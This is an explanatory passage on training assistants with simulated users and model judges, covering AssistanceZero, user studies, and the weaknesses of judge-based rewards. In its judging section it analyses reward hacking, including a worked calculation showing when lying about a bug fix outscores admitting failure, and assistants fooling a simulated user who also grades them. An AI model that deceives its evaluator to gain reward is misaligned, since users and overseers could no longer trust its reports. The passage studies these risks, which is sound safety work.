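The team changed only the simulated user and tested the resulting assistants with 283 people. When the simulated user was a language model prompted to play a person, people preferred the trained assistant to the original 51% of the time, no better than chance. When it was a model fine-tuned on real users' messages, people preferred the trained assistant 58% of the time. Using a larger model as the simulated user improved the assistant's performance on a standard benchmark only when that model was fine-tuned. As in Minecraft, imitating real people mattered more than making the simulated human more capable.

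*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that models role-playing as users cooperate so readily that they can make an assistant look better than it is. A user simulator trained with reinforcement learning and rewarded only for covering its task can learn to put everything into its first message, according to *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026). An assistant trained with such a simulator would have nothing to ask about.

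### When a model judges the result

In the Minecraft game, the training program calculates the reward exactly from the blueprint. For conversations, the proposal replaces this calculation with a judge's opinion. *AssistanceZero* argues that this still gives the assistant less incentive to deceive than RLHF does, because an assistant that fooled the simulated user would get a low score from a judge who knows the task.

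Admitting failure scores higher on average than lying about it only if the judge catches enough false claims. Suppose the judge gives 9 points for a reply that seems to fix a bug, 3 for an honest admission of failure, and 0 for a false claim it catches. If it catches a fraction f of false claims, lying about the fix scores 9 × (1 − f) on average, which is more than 3 whenever f is below two thirds. Giving the judge the task description helps it identify replies that miss the point, but doesn't help it check facts that appear nowhere in the conversation, such as whether the code runs. Hidden tests are better for this, though they catch only the faults their author thought to test for.

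Suh and colleagues recognise that an assistant can overfit to a judge's biases. They trained with two judges and used three different models to score the benchmark. Their user study shows that training on judges' scores can produce an assistant that people prefer, but that a higher score doesn't guarantee this. The assistant trained with the role-playing user improved its score in training without becoming more popular with people. Because all the assistants had the same judges, the experiment doesn't measure how much the judges' errors mattered.

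The description of the task can also be wrong. In the study, a language model wrote the description after reading the conversation, so it could leave out things the user wanted but never mentioned. The judge would then give full marks to a reply that ignored them.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) replaces the separate judge with ratings from the simulated user. Assistants trained on these ratings did better on a benchmark than assistants trained on an external judge's scores, and the training took much less computation. But if the same model plays the user and gives the reward, an assistant that fools the user also gets the reward, which removes the safeguard that the Minecraft team proposed.

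An assistant trained with a judge can still be uncertain which task the user has in mind, which gives it a reason to ask. But if the judge overrates confident answers on every task, nothing the user says will make a hesitant reply score higher in training. The error is then in the reward formula, as in Carey's example of the wrong sign.
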